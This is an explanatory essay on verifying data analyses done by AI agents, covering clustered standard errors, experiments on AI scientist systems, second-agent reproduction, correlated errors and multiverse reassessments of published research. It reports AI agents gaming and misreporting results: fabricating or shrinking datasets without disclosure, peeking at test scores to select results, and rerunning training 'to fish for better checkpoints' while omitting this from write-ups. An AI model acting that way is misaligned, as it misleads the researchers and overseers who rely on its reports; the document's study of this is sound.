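Suppose 160 nurses each discharge 50 of the hospital's 8,000 patients. Half the nurses call all their patients and the other half call none. Some nurses prepare patients for discharge better than others, so the outcomes of two patients with the same nurse have a correlation of 0.1. With m patients per nurse and a correlation of ρ, the true standard error is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

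√(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = √(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4.

The 8,000 patients carry about as much information as 1,356 independent ones. If 9% of the patients who got calls return, compared with 11% of the others, the two calculations look like this:

| | Ignoring nurses | Allowing for nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Standard error | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 95% confidence interval | −3.3 to −0.7 | −5.2 to +1.2 |
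| p-value | 0.003 | 0.22 |

The estimate is the same in both columns, but only the first would persuade the manager that calls work. If calls had no effect, an analysis that ignored the nurses would still show a significant effect 42% of the time.

Collecting more patients from the same nurses makes the understatement worse, with the factor reaching 7.1 at 500 patients per nurse. If every nurse had instead called a random half of their own patients, differences between nurses would largely cancel out and the usual formula would be about right. A checker therefore needs to know how the hospital assigned the calls, which the code may not show.

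### Four experiments on AI scientist systems

In all these examples, the error could come from carelessness, a poor rule of thumb or a preference for good results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah try to separate such causes in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research from idea to finished paper.

The models were weak by current standards. Both systems used their default models, except that The AI Scientist v2 wrote code with OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025. The researchers substituted it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was withdrawing. The exact rates may not apply to current agents, but the experimental designs don't depend on the model.

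The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each case is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected, for example "accept if there are exactly three triangles and the fourth symbol is red". The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

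The first experiment tested how systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to extremely hard. The datasets had meaningless names and appeared in random order. In one version, the system also received a reference score for each dataset, supposedly the best result so far. These scores were higher for easier datasets.

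Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs with reference scores, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. Random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs. Without reference scores, the rate was 79.6%. The scores had a larger effect on The AI Scientist v2, raising the share of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels from 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread, to 47.1%. A paper based on the choices it made with scores would probably report high accuracy, and a rerun would reproduce it.

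The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to test whether the systems peeked at the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then disagree with the flipped labels and score 80% or 70%. A score well above this ceiling would suggest that the system had used the test labels or changed the test set.

Luo and colleagues found no peeking in 20 runs of each system, but the method can miss mild cases. Nine of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 60%, so a little peeking would not have raised their scores above the ceiling.

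In five runs The AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling, four times with 97% to 100%. It had often used only part of the data it was given or made up an easier dataset. Agent Laboratory did each once and disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't disclose them either. This makes the baseline unfair, because the paper compares a score of 100% on data the agent made up with a reference score of 70% or 80% on the real data.

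The third experiment tested for misuse of metrics. The researchers defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then added errors to the test labels that lowered one score more than the other. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher score.

Neither system did so consistently. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory used it alone in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the favourable one. When the colour measure came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used both measures in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it used neither and substituted something else, such as a measure it had devised. Luo and colleagues saw arbitrary choices but no evidence of deliberate misuse. An arbitrary choice can still give the wrong answer,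 and a reader who sees only the final script cannot tell it from deliberate misuse.

The last experiment tested how the systems select results. Both run several candidate experiments and have a language model choose which to develop or report. The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their scores on the training and validation data, which a system may legitimately use to choose. At first, the test scores followed the same order. The researchers then swapped them, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst candidate had the best. A system that ignored test results would choose the same candidates as before. The table shows how often each system chose the best and worst candidates in 200 trials:

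| Candidate, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. This is the same kind of selection as picking the best of 20 guessing classifiers. The experiment doesn't measure how much this selection inflated the reported accuracy. With five independent candidates and the 10,000 test cases used here, luck would add only about half a percentage point. The inflation becomes serious when a system tries hundreds of candidates on a small test set.

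### Reproducible, honest and rejected

More recent agents can disclose unfavourable results and still produce poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

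The agents did all the engineering and supplied a single script to reproduce every result. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to search for significant results or report selectively. The researchers checked the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

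The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and presented this as evidence that such signals offer no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example" because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. A script that reruns those tests will produce the same results, but the conclusion also covers signals the agent never tried.

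The agent's replacement detector beat two established methods on synthetic data, but the agent had written its own version of one of them even though the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original. The paper didn't compare the detector with either method on real data, where its AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.60.

The other question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent tested five traits, apparently picked by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful". It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this may be circular, because a model trained on text full of such words will use more of them whether or not its personality has changed in any broader sense. He also thought the results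 were clearly due to "post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing results. There was no concealment in the logs, but an agent can make such choices and describe them openly.

Both agents gave up on their best ideas early. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments that might have missed a real effect. Both used less than half of their model-use budget. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

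Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harsher. A second attempt at the tabular-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way, with an honest negative result based on experiments that were too small. Both models are now at least a generation old.

### Noise reported as progress

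The research group Epoch AI found that agents behaved less honestly when they had a score to beat. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers compared the methods at similar training times and excluded improvements that didn't count. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the human method from their training data but still scored lower than it did.

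When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 struggled, they repeated almost identical training runs. The scores of such runs vary by chance, so the best of several looks like progress even if the method does nothing. Their transcripts show that both models recognised this. Claude Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the runs only in passing and for only some of the measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

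The different assignments may explain why these agents inflated their results and the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did not. Repeating a run can raise a score, but it does little to persuade an expert reviewer that an idea is good. When the target is a score, it would be fairer to run the baseline as many times as the new method and compare their averages, since the best of ten runs will usually beat a single run of the same method.

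## Does it help to have a second agent redo the analysis from scratch?

A second agent that starts from the research question can show whether a result depends on choices the first agent never mentioned, but it is much worse at showing that the result is right.

Suppose the hospital manager gives the discharge table to a new agent that hasn't seen the original script, and it leaves out booked chemotherapy sessions. As in the earlier example, the reduction of 4.6 points becomes an increase of 2.0. The manager now knows that the answer depends on what counts as a readmission, which the original report never discussed.

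### Identical settings, different results

The second agent can be the same model run again. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times. Temperature controls how readily a language model picks a less probable next word. Even at zero, where the model should stick to the most probable word, some runs diverged, and a few estimates would have led to different conclusions about the same question. Tiny rounding differences in the provider's hardware can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. A random seed can make a finished script repeatable, but setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that the model will write the same script again.

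The runs matched a human analyst's output least often in the two steps that identified and counted reappointments, and more often in the regression that followed. When the models' reappointment rates differed from the human's, they were nearly always lower, so averaging many runs would not have recovered the human figure. Cui and Alexander don't treat that figure as the only right answer. They recommend repeating any such analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the whole distribution of results.

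### Rebuilding the code from the written method

*AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower job for the second agent. An "analyst" model writes a workflow (a step-by-step description of the analysis), the code and a conclusion. An "inspector" model receives the workflow and the location of the data, but not the code, and writes its own program. If the two programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible; otherwise, the analyst has to revise it.

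The argument for this scheme is that human experts are good at judging methods, but checking code line by line is slow. If another model can reproduce the result from the description of the method alone, the description presumably contains everything that matters, so the expert can read it instead of the code.

Zeng and colleagues tested five analyst models and three inspectors on 1,032 tasks with known answers. Solutions that passed inspection were correct 64.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for those that ran but failed inspection. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a solution is correct, and more than a third of the solutions that passed were wrong.

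The gap was wider on the hardest of the three benchmarks. After revision, 71.6% of the workflows from OpenAI's o3-mini passed, slightly more than the 66.5% for two human analysts. But no model got more than 35.6% of the answers right, while the humans got 66.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, was the most accurate model on the easiest benchmark but had the lowest pass rates, often because its workflows left out steps. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

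A pass also doesn't prove that the description is complete. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents rebuilt published social science analyses without the original code. When a paper's description was unclear, the stronger agents more often made the same assumption as the original researchers, so the ambiguity caused no mismatch. If the hospital workflow doesn't explain how to treat an empty cell in the call column, and both models assume "no call", the results will agree and the expert who reads the workflow won't learn that there was a choice. Better models may therefore be less useful for finding gaps in a description, because they are better at filling them in.

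A mismatch between the two analyses often comes from a gap in the description of the methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. With the 2014 paper's code, both agents reproduced nearly all of the coefficients exactly. With only the description of the methods, they matched about 1% exactly, although Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%. The 2014 paper and its supplement left four choices undocumented, including how to handle household incomes recorded as 999,996, a code for "no answer".

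### 150 agents and one market

The pilot study by Gao and Xiao, part of which was used as an example earlier, shows in detail where regenerated analyses diverge. The study used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent had to test whether six features of the market had changed, using more than 7 billion trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. It chose its own measures, estimated the average change per year and submitted a report with its code. A typical agent took 53 minutes and cost $3.17.

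| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Width of the middle half of estimates, in points | Choice that explained most variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | absolute or signed values (17%) |
| Quoted bid-ask spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | logarithms or raw values (88%) |
| Realised bid-ask spread (the part that dealers keep as profit) | +4.75% | 5.28 | how to weight trades (14%) |
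| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | logarithms or raw values (21%) |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 | type of measure (62%) |

The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread precisely, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. The agents also had to determine whether "daily trading volume" had changed, but the instructions didn't specify whether to measure it in dollars or shares. The 90 agents that counted dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, so someone who read only one report would have had no sign that other agents had found the opposite.

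Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Two AI reviewers sent each agent written criticism, and 42% of the agents changed a measure in response. But the width of the range covering the middle half of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every feature. Across all six features, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

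Next, each agent read the five reports with the highest ratings. This time the estimates converged, with their spread shrinking by 80% to 99% within the types of measure where agents came together. On market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used one measure switched to the one in the top reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. A good argument for either measure should have led agents to switch mostly in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were largely imitating the reports. In trial runs where agents weren't isolated from each other, some had found and copied other agents' files. A second agent is therefore useful as a check only if it can't see the first one's work.

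The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, the most common form of regression. In an earlier study of 164 human teams with similar questions, 58% of the teams averaged the percentage changes from each period to the next, but none of the agents did this. The wording of the instructions may have favoured a trend line.

The missing method may not matter much here, because averaging percentage changes is biased. A quantity that halves and then doubles is back where it began, but its average percentage change is +25%. According to *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, this bias was a major source of disagreement among the human teams. Menkveld (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, compares the human estimates with 158 produced by AI. Some human estimates of annual change fell below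 −100,000%, but no AI estimate was similarly extreme. Menkveld calls this a benevolent kind of AI error because it removes a bias. When every agent chooses the same method, the choice may reflect good practice or a shared blind spot, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

Some of the agreement depended on the model. Every Opus agent measured market efficiency with one statistic, while 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the independent stage with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents counted volume in shares. The middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 points, so a researcher who had used Codex alone would have had little reason to suspect that the question could be read two ways. More agents of the same kind mostly find the same choices, so Gao and Xiao had a single agent list the options when they later assessed ten published papers.

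### Opposite conclusions about the same quantity

Agents can disagree even when the question is more precise than in the volume example. Bertran and colleagues' agents were told exactly which quantity to estimate. Across three datasets and four models, 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%) passed the AI auditor, and even among these, some reached opposite conclusions.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis also depended on the prompt. It differed by 34 to 66 percentage points across datasets between a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible and one that openly encouraged the agent to search for supporting results. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

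Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied whether football referees penalise dark-skinned players more often, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, and the choices the team had not documented didn't change the conclusion, so regenerating that analysis provided some reassurance.

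Two agents can get similar estimates and still draw different conclusions from them. Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Most of the agents' estimates were similar to the humans'. Then the researchers told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. Codex supported it in 5, up from 3. Anyone comparing two analyses should therefore compare the estimates before the conclusions, and check what rule each agent used to draw its conclusion.

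Telling these agents that they believed in the hypothesis had no detectable effect on their average estimates. That seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, whose agents reported opposing effects when given opposing beliefs about the same question. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues made each agent fit 100 models and report one, which left plenty of room for selection, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models that an agent ran.

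### When agents share a mistake

If agents made mistakes independently, a few matching results would be strong evidence. Suppose instead that with probability c all the agents share an error, for example because they misread a column in the same way. Otherwise each agent independently makes the same particular error with probability p. The chance that k agents all agree on the wrong answer is then

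c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the first doesn't change, so the total never falls below c. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.2, a single agent is wrong 28% of the time. The last column shows what would happen if agents had the same error rate but shared nothing:

| Number of agents | All agree on the wrong answer, with shared errors | The same, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
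| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.0003% |

The manager sees only that the agents agree, and wants to know how likely they are to be wrong. If an agent that doesn't make the error gets the right answer, two agents agree on the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.8² = 57.6%. They both make the error with probability 13.6%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 13.6 / (13.6 + 57.6) = 19%. That is lower than the 28% for a single agent, but if a third agent also agrees, the chance is still 19%.

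Nobody has measured c for data analysis in general, and it will differ between tasks. Evidence from outside data analysis suggests it is often far from zero. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

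*Taxi* (2026) examined four agents that had judged whether 2,737 warnings about security flaws in software were real. All four were wrong about 574 of the warnings. If their errors had been independent, that number would have been about 120. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single software project whose code looks vulnerable, so some of these apparent errors may be due to wrong labels in the benchmark. Without that project, all four agents were still wrong about 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65.

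Using models from different companies should reduce c but won't eliminate it. In the study of mouse brains discussed earlier, only Claude Code reversed left and right, but both agents mistook separate files for separate recording sessions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they came from the same developer, and also if they were more accurate. Better agents may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger fraction of them in common.

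Software engineers have long used a similar kind of redundancy called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and a vote among the versions hides the faults of any one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that this depends on the versions failing independently, which most research on AI-written code doesn't test. Even so, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and found that groups of AI-written programs were more reliable on average than single ones. But those programs all had to meet the same specification. In data analysis, agents may also fill gaps in the question differently, and a vote can't settle which question the user meant. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents would have voted 90 to 60 for rising volume because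 more of them had measured volume in dollars.

### How to read a match or a mismatch

When a second agent's result differs from the original, it helps to find the choice that caused the difference. The manager can change one choice at a time in the original script until it gives the new result. If the cause is a coding mistake or a misread column, one of the results is wrong. If the cause is the treatment of booked returns, the result that leaves them out is the one that answers the manager's question. If both options are defensible, the report should give both results.

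Disagreement between two analyses doesn't by itself show that either contains a mistake. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, reviewers passed analyses from opposing sides at similar rates. If agents redo the analysis many times, a reader can see whether the reported result is unusual. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. Of the human analyses of immigration they checked, 13.5% were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses. A low m-value doesn't mean the result is wrong, and the value depends on which analyses the agents try.

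When the results match, the finding holds across whatever choices the agents made differently, and an accidental coding slip in one script becomes a less likely explanation. If the agents made all the same choices, the match does little more than make such a slip less likely. The manager should compare the scripts before counting how many agents agree, then list the assumptions they share and check them with someone who knows the data. In the hospital, a nurse could probably say straight away whether an empty cell means that nobody called.

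## How often do reproducible results fail a test of validity?

Nobody has measured how often reproducible results fail a test of validity in a large sample of analyses written by agents. Most of the evidence concerns published analyses by people, some of which agents later reassessed, so it is only indirect evidence about agent-written pipelines. People and agents may make different mistakes, and published papers have usually passed peer review, unlike the hospital agent's report.

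Researchers rarely know the true answer, so they use tests that an invalid result is likely to fail. They reanalyse the data in other reasonable ways, try new data, search the code for mistakes, or look for an "effect" where none can exist. Failing a test is a reason to doubt the result, but some tests give stronger reasons than others.

### Three tests of social science

SCORE, the American programme that tested claims in the social and behavioural sciences, released its main results in April 2026. The claims came from papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018.

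In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for 24%. They counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the published one, and approximately reproduced if the statistics came within 15% (or within 0.05, for p-values). When the original authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely, according to the Center for Open Science. When the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figures were 38% and 11%.

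For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data. The analysts disagreed much more about the size of effects than about their direction. The effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 34% of the reanalyses, and within 0.2 in 57%. In 74%, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

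In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data. They found that 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The effects were also smaller, with a correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Selection probably accounts for part of this. If journals mostly publish significant results, many of those results will be inflated by luck, just as the best of 20 guessing classifiers scores above 50%. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, because the replication can also be unlucky, or the effect may differ between populations.

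These percentages come from different sets of papers, so they don't track the same results across all three tests. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between pairs of the three measures: reproducibility, robustness and replicability. Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in another. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably misestimated, because whether a claim had reproduced partly determined whether anyone tested its robustness.

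The comparison between fields also shows no sign that fields with more reproducible results have more replicable findings. Economics had one of the highest reproducibility rates (70%) and the lowest replicability rate (43%), while education had the lowest reproducibility rate (25%) and the highest replicability rate (63%). The margins of error on the replicability rates are wide and overlap, so the ranking of fields by replicability may be due to chance.

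### Coding errors in papers that reproduce

SCORE's reproduction rates don't show how many of the reproduced analyses contained mistakes. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes in 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, all in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Teams of researchers spent an average of 13 days on each article. They found that 85% of the results were reproducible. The teams fixed folder names and missing packages, and didn't count these problems as failures.

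They also found coding errors in about 25% of the articles. Not all the errors affected the conclusions, but the serious ones included many duplicated observations and wrong labels on the main treatment variable.

Brodeur and colleagues don't report how many of the reproducible articles contained errors, but a range can be calculated if the 85% reproducibility rate is treated as a share of articles. Coding errors were found in 25% of all articles. If every article that failed to reproduce had a coding error, reproducible articles with errors would make up 10% of all articles. If no failed article had one, they would make up 25%. The share of reproducible articles with a known coding error is therefore between 10/85 (12%) and 25/85 (29%).

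The true share is probably higher, because only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, nobody could check the first steps of the pipeline. An agent that provides everything from the raw file onwards makes this kind of search easier.

When the teams tried other reasonable analyses, 72% of the estimates that had been significant stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect hardly changed. The share was lowest, at 45% of 96 estimates, when the teams changed how the outcome was measured, compared with 78% when they changed the main explanatory variable. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the 72% would probably have been lower if all the teams had been as experienced. The sample also makes results look more robust than they would across journals generally, since few journals enforce data sharing as strictly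 as these do.

### Ten papers that all reproduced

In the studies described so far, people did the checking. After their 150-agent pilot, Gao and Xiao built a system in which agents reassess a published paper. One agent reproduces the main estimate, and another lists the analytical choices behind it. Before anyone has seen an alternative result, a third agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid and picks the significance test. After a separate agent reviews the code, the system runs every combination of the accepted options for the most consequential choices. Each combination is called a specification. The published conclusion "survives" in a specification if the estimate has the same sign as the published one and a p-value below 0.05.

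The researchers applied this to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they don't name. All ten main estimates reproduced. The survival rates, over 1,755 specifications in total, ranged from 0% to 78%:

| Paper | Published sign | Survives | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Control variables measured after the treatment |
| B | 72% | 9% | Which observations to treat as independent |
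| C | 95% | 3% | Which observations to treat as independent |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | A subsample that depends on behaviour after the treatment |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | The same subsample |
| E | 22% | 0% | Units already treated used as a comparison group |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | No decisive problem |
| F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% | The form in which the treatment enters the model |
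| G | 95% | 17% | A data-cleaning rule, and the significance test |
| H | 77% | 0% | The significance test |
| I | 64% | 10% | Whether to adjust for a trend that began earlier |
| J | 93% | 47% | A placebo test |

In each of papers A, C and D, the agents rated one of the paper's own headline choices invalid. Paper C has the same problem as the hospital analysis that ignored nurses. The treatment applied to whole areas, but the paper calculated its standard errors as if smaller units within an area were independent. Correcting this makes the finding less certain, raising the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150. The estimate itself is stable, and the typical specification gives an effect about 1.2 times the published one.

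Paper A adjusts for variables that the policy it studies may itself have changed. A study of the hospital's calls would have the same problem if it adjusted for how many patients later saw their doctor, because a call may be the reason they went. Without those variables, all 216 specifications still show an effect in the published direction, but the typical estimate is about half the published size. In paper D, the subsample that matters for the interpretation depends on a choice people made after the policy change, and it leaves out nearly all the affected observations from after the change.

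Paper H failed a more direct test. It analyses a treatment that was assigned at random, so the agents could redraw the assignment to create datasets in which the treatment had no effect. The paper's estimates on these datasets should have averaged zero, but they averaged about four-fifths of the published estimate. A version of the model that does average zero on such datasets gives an estimate about 40% smaller on the real data, and that estimate is far from statistically significant.

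A reader of these papers would have had little warning of these problems. In five of the ten, the paper's own data contradict an explicit assurance about some choice or check. One paper states that calculating standard errors at the level of treatment assignment doesn't change the results, but all of its headline results lose statistical significance when the agents do this. But choices that the original researchers had discussed and defended often held up.

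### Why a low survival rate is not proof of error

A real effect can fail many defensible tests because they are less precise than the original analysis. Suppose the hospital's calls work, and the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The study has an 80% chance of a significant result. Suppose a reasonable alternative analysis drops half the patients, perhaps by keeping only first admissions. The standard error grows by a factor of √2, so the effect is now 1.98 standard errors from zero, and the chance of significance falls to 51%. If most of the specifications were like this, about half of them would fail even though none contained a mistake.

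The survival rate also depends on which specifications the agents propose. It weights them all equally, even when some are similar, and leaves out any analysis that no agent proposed. When Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole assessment, it reached the original verdict on six of the ten papers. For paper I, it never proposed the trend adjustment, and the survival rate was 46% instead of 10%. For paper H, it chose a different significance test, which the original assessment had also required as a secondary check, and found 38% survival instead of zero. Statisticians could defend either test, so the zero in the table partly reflects the choice of test.

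Other evidence can support a paper's conclusion even when its rate is low. Paper B's result survives in only 9% of specifications, but none of the estimates with the opposite sign is close to significant. The paper also has a second research design, outside the grid of specifications, which compares candidates just above and below the cut-off for selection and supports the conclusion much more strongly.

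A high rate does not show that a result is valid either. Paper J's conclusion holds in 91 of 192 specifications, one of the higher rates in the table, but in 90 of those 91, the same analysis also finds an "effect" before the treatment took place.

The ten papers can't establish a general failure rate either. Gao and Xiao chose three while they were still building the system, drew five at random from the non-experimental papers the journal published in a single year, and chose two because they were about information systems. They didn't drop any paper after seeing its results. But they considered only papers whose materials were good enough to reproduce the main estimate, so the perfect reproduction rate is largely a result of how they selected the papers.

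### A quarter of specifications in finance

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) is a later and larger study in which agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reassessed 324 papers in much the same way. Each paper uses one of 13 natural experiments. These are events, such as a new rule for only some firms, that researchers analyse as if someone had run an experiment.

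The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. They counted an estimate as reproduced only if it was significant at the 10% level, had the right sign and was close to the published size. They had to rebuild the data for nearly all the papers, often from newer versions of the original databases, so the 42% does not measure how often rerunning an analysis on the same data gives the same result. When they could find the original researchers' data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18 estimates (83%).

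On average, a paper's claim held in 25% of its specifications, even with a looser significance threshold than before (p below 0.10), and 23% of the claims held in none. The estimates had the published sign in an average of 68% of specifications, so direction again held up better than significance.

The low average mixes two problems, because a claim can fail if it is fragile or if the agents rebuilt its data badly. Among the claims that the agents did reproduce, the average share was 41%, compared with 14% for the rest. For most of the reproduced claims, the study also shows how survival changes as the analysis moves away from the original:

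| Choices that differ from the paper's own | Specifications in which a reproduced claim holds |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three or more | 47% |

The first row is below 100% mainly because the agents chose their own significance tests. Nearly a fifth of these claims therefore failed before the agents made any other notable change.

For 50 of 306 claims (16%), a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome. This fits the drop to 45% that Brodeur and colleagues found when their teams changed the outcome measure.

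The finance study is itself a large analysis by agents, and some of its errors remain. In the first round of checks, an auditing agent found critical errors in the code for 49 papers, and the other agents fixed them all. After the last round, 108 less severe but still serious problems remained open for 69 papers, and 14 of those problems can change the estimates. The rebuilt samples were also often the wrong size. The agents' number of observations differed from the published number by more than 1% for 141 of the 163 claims that they failed to reproduce and for which both numbers were available.

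Gao and Xiao also ran each paper through the process only once, so they can't say how much the ratings would change with another set of agents. They argue against expecting any study's results to hold in every defensible specification, partly because researchers might respond by reporting only the checks their results pass.

### Cancer findings that held up

Results from medical research are much more reassuring. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* introduces SEER-Repro, a collection of 20 papers that use data from SEER, a cancer registry run by the US National Cancer Institute. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new code for each paper and reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5% of the published value. The rate for individual papers ranged from 53% to 99.5%.

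The researchers then had several agents test the 579 findings that had reproduced in every detail. The agents changed one analytical choice at a time, such as which tumours to include, and a language model scored the effect on the paper's conclusions from 1 to 9. For 55 findings (9.5%), at least one change scored 7 or more, a score indicating a reversal, a loss of support or a major qualification. Only 14 findings (2.4%) were flagged by more than one of the six agent set-ups.

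Even these flags were mostly false alarms. One of the researchers, who has medical expertise and knows the registry, examined ten high-scoring cases in depth and dismissed nine. In two of the nine, the alternative was probably worse than the original choice. In one, an agent had replaced the registry's own category for bone tumours with a list of body sites. This added 3,974 records and made survival appear to improve significantly, but it also changed which disease the analysis covered. The other seven cases needed only a small qualification.

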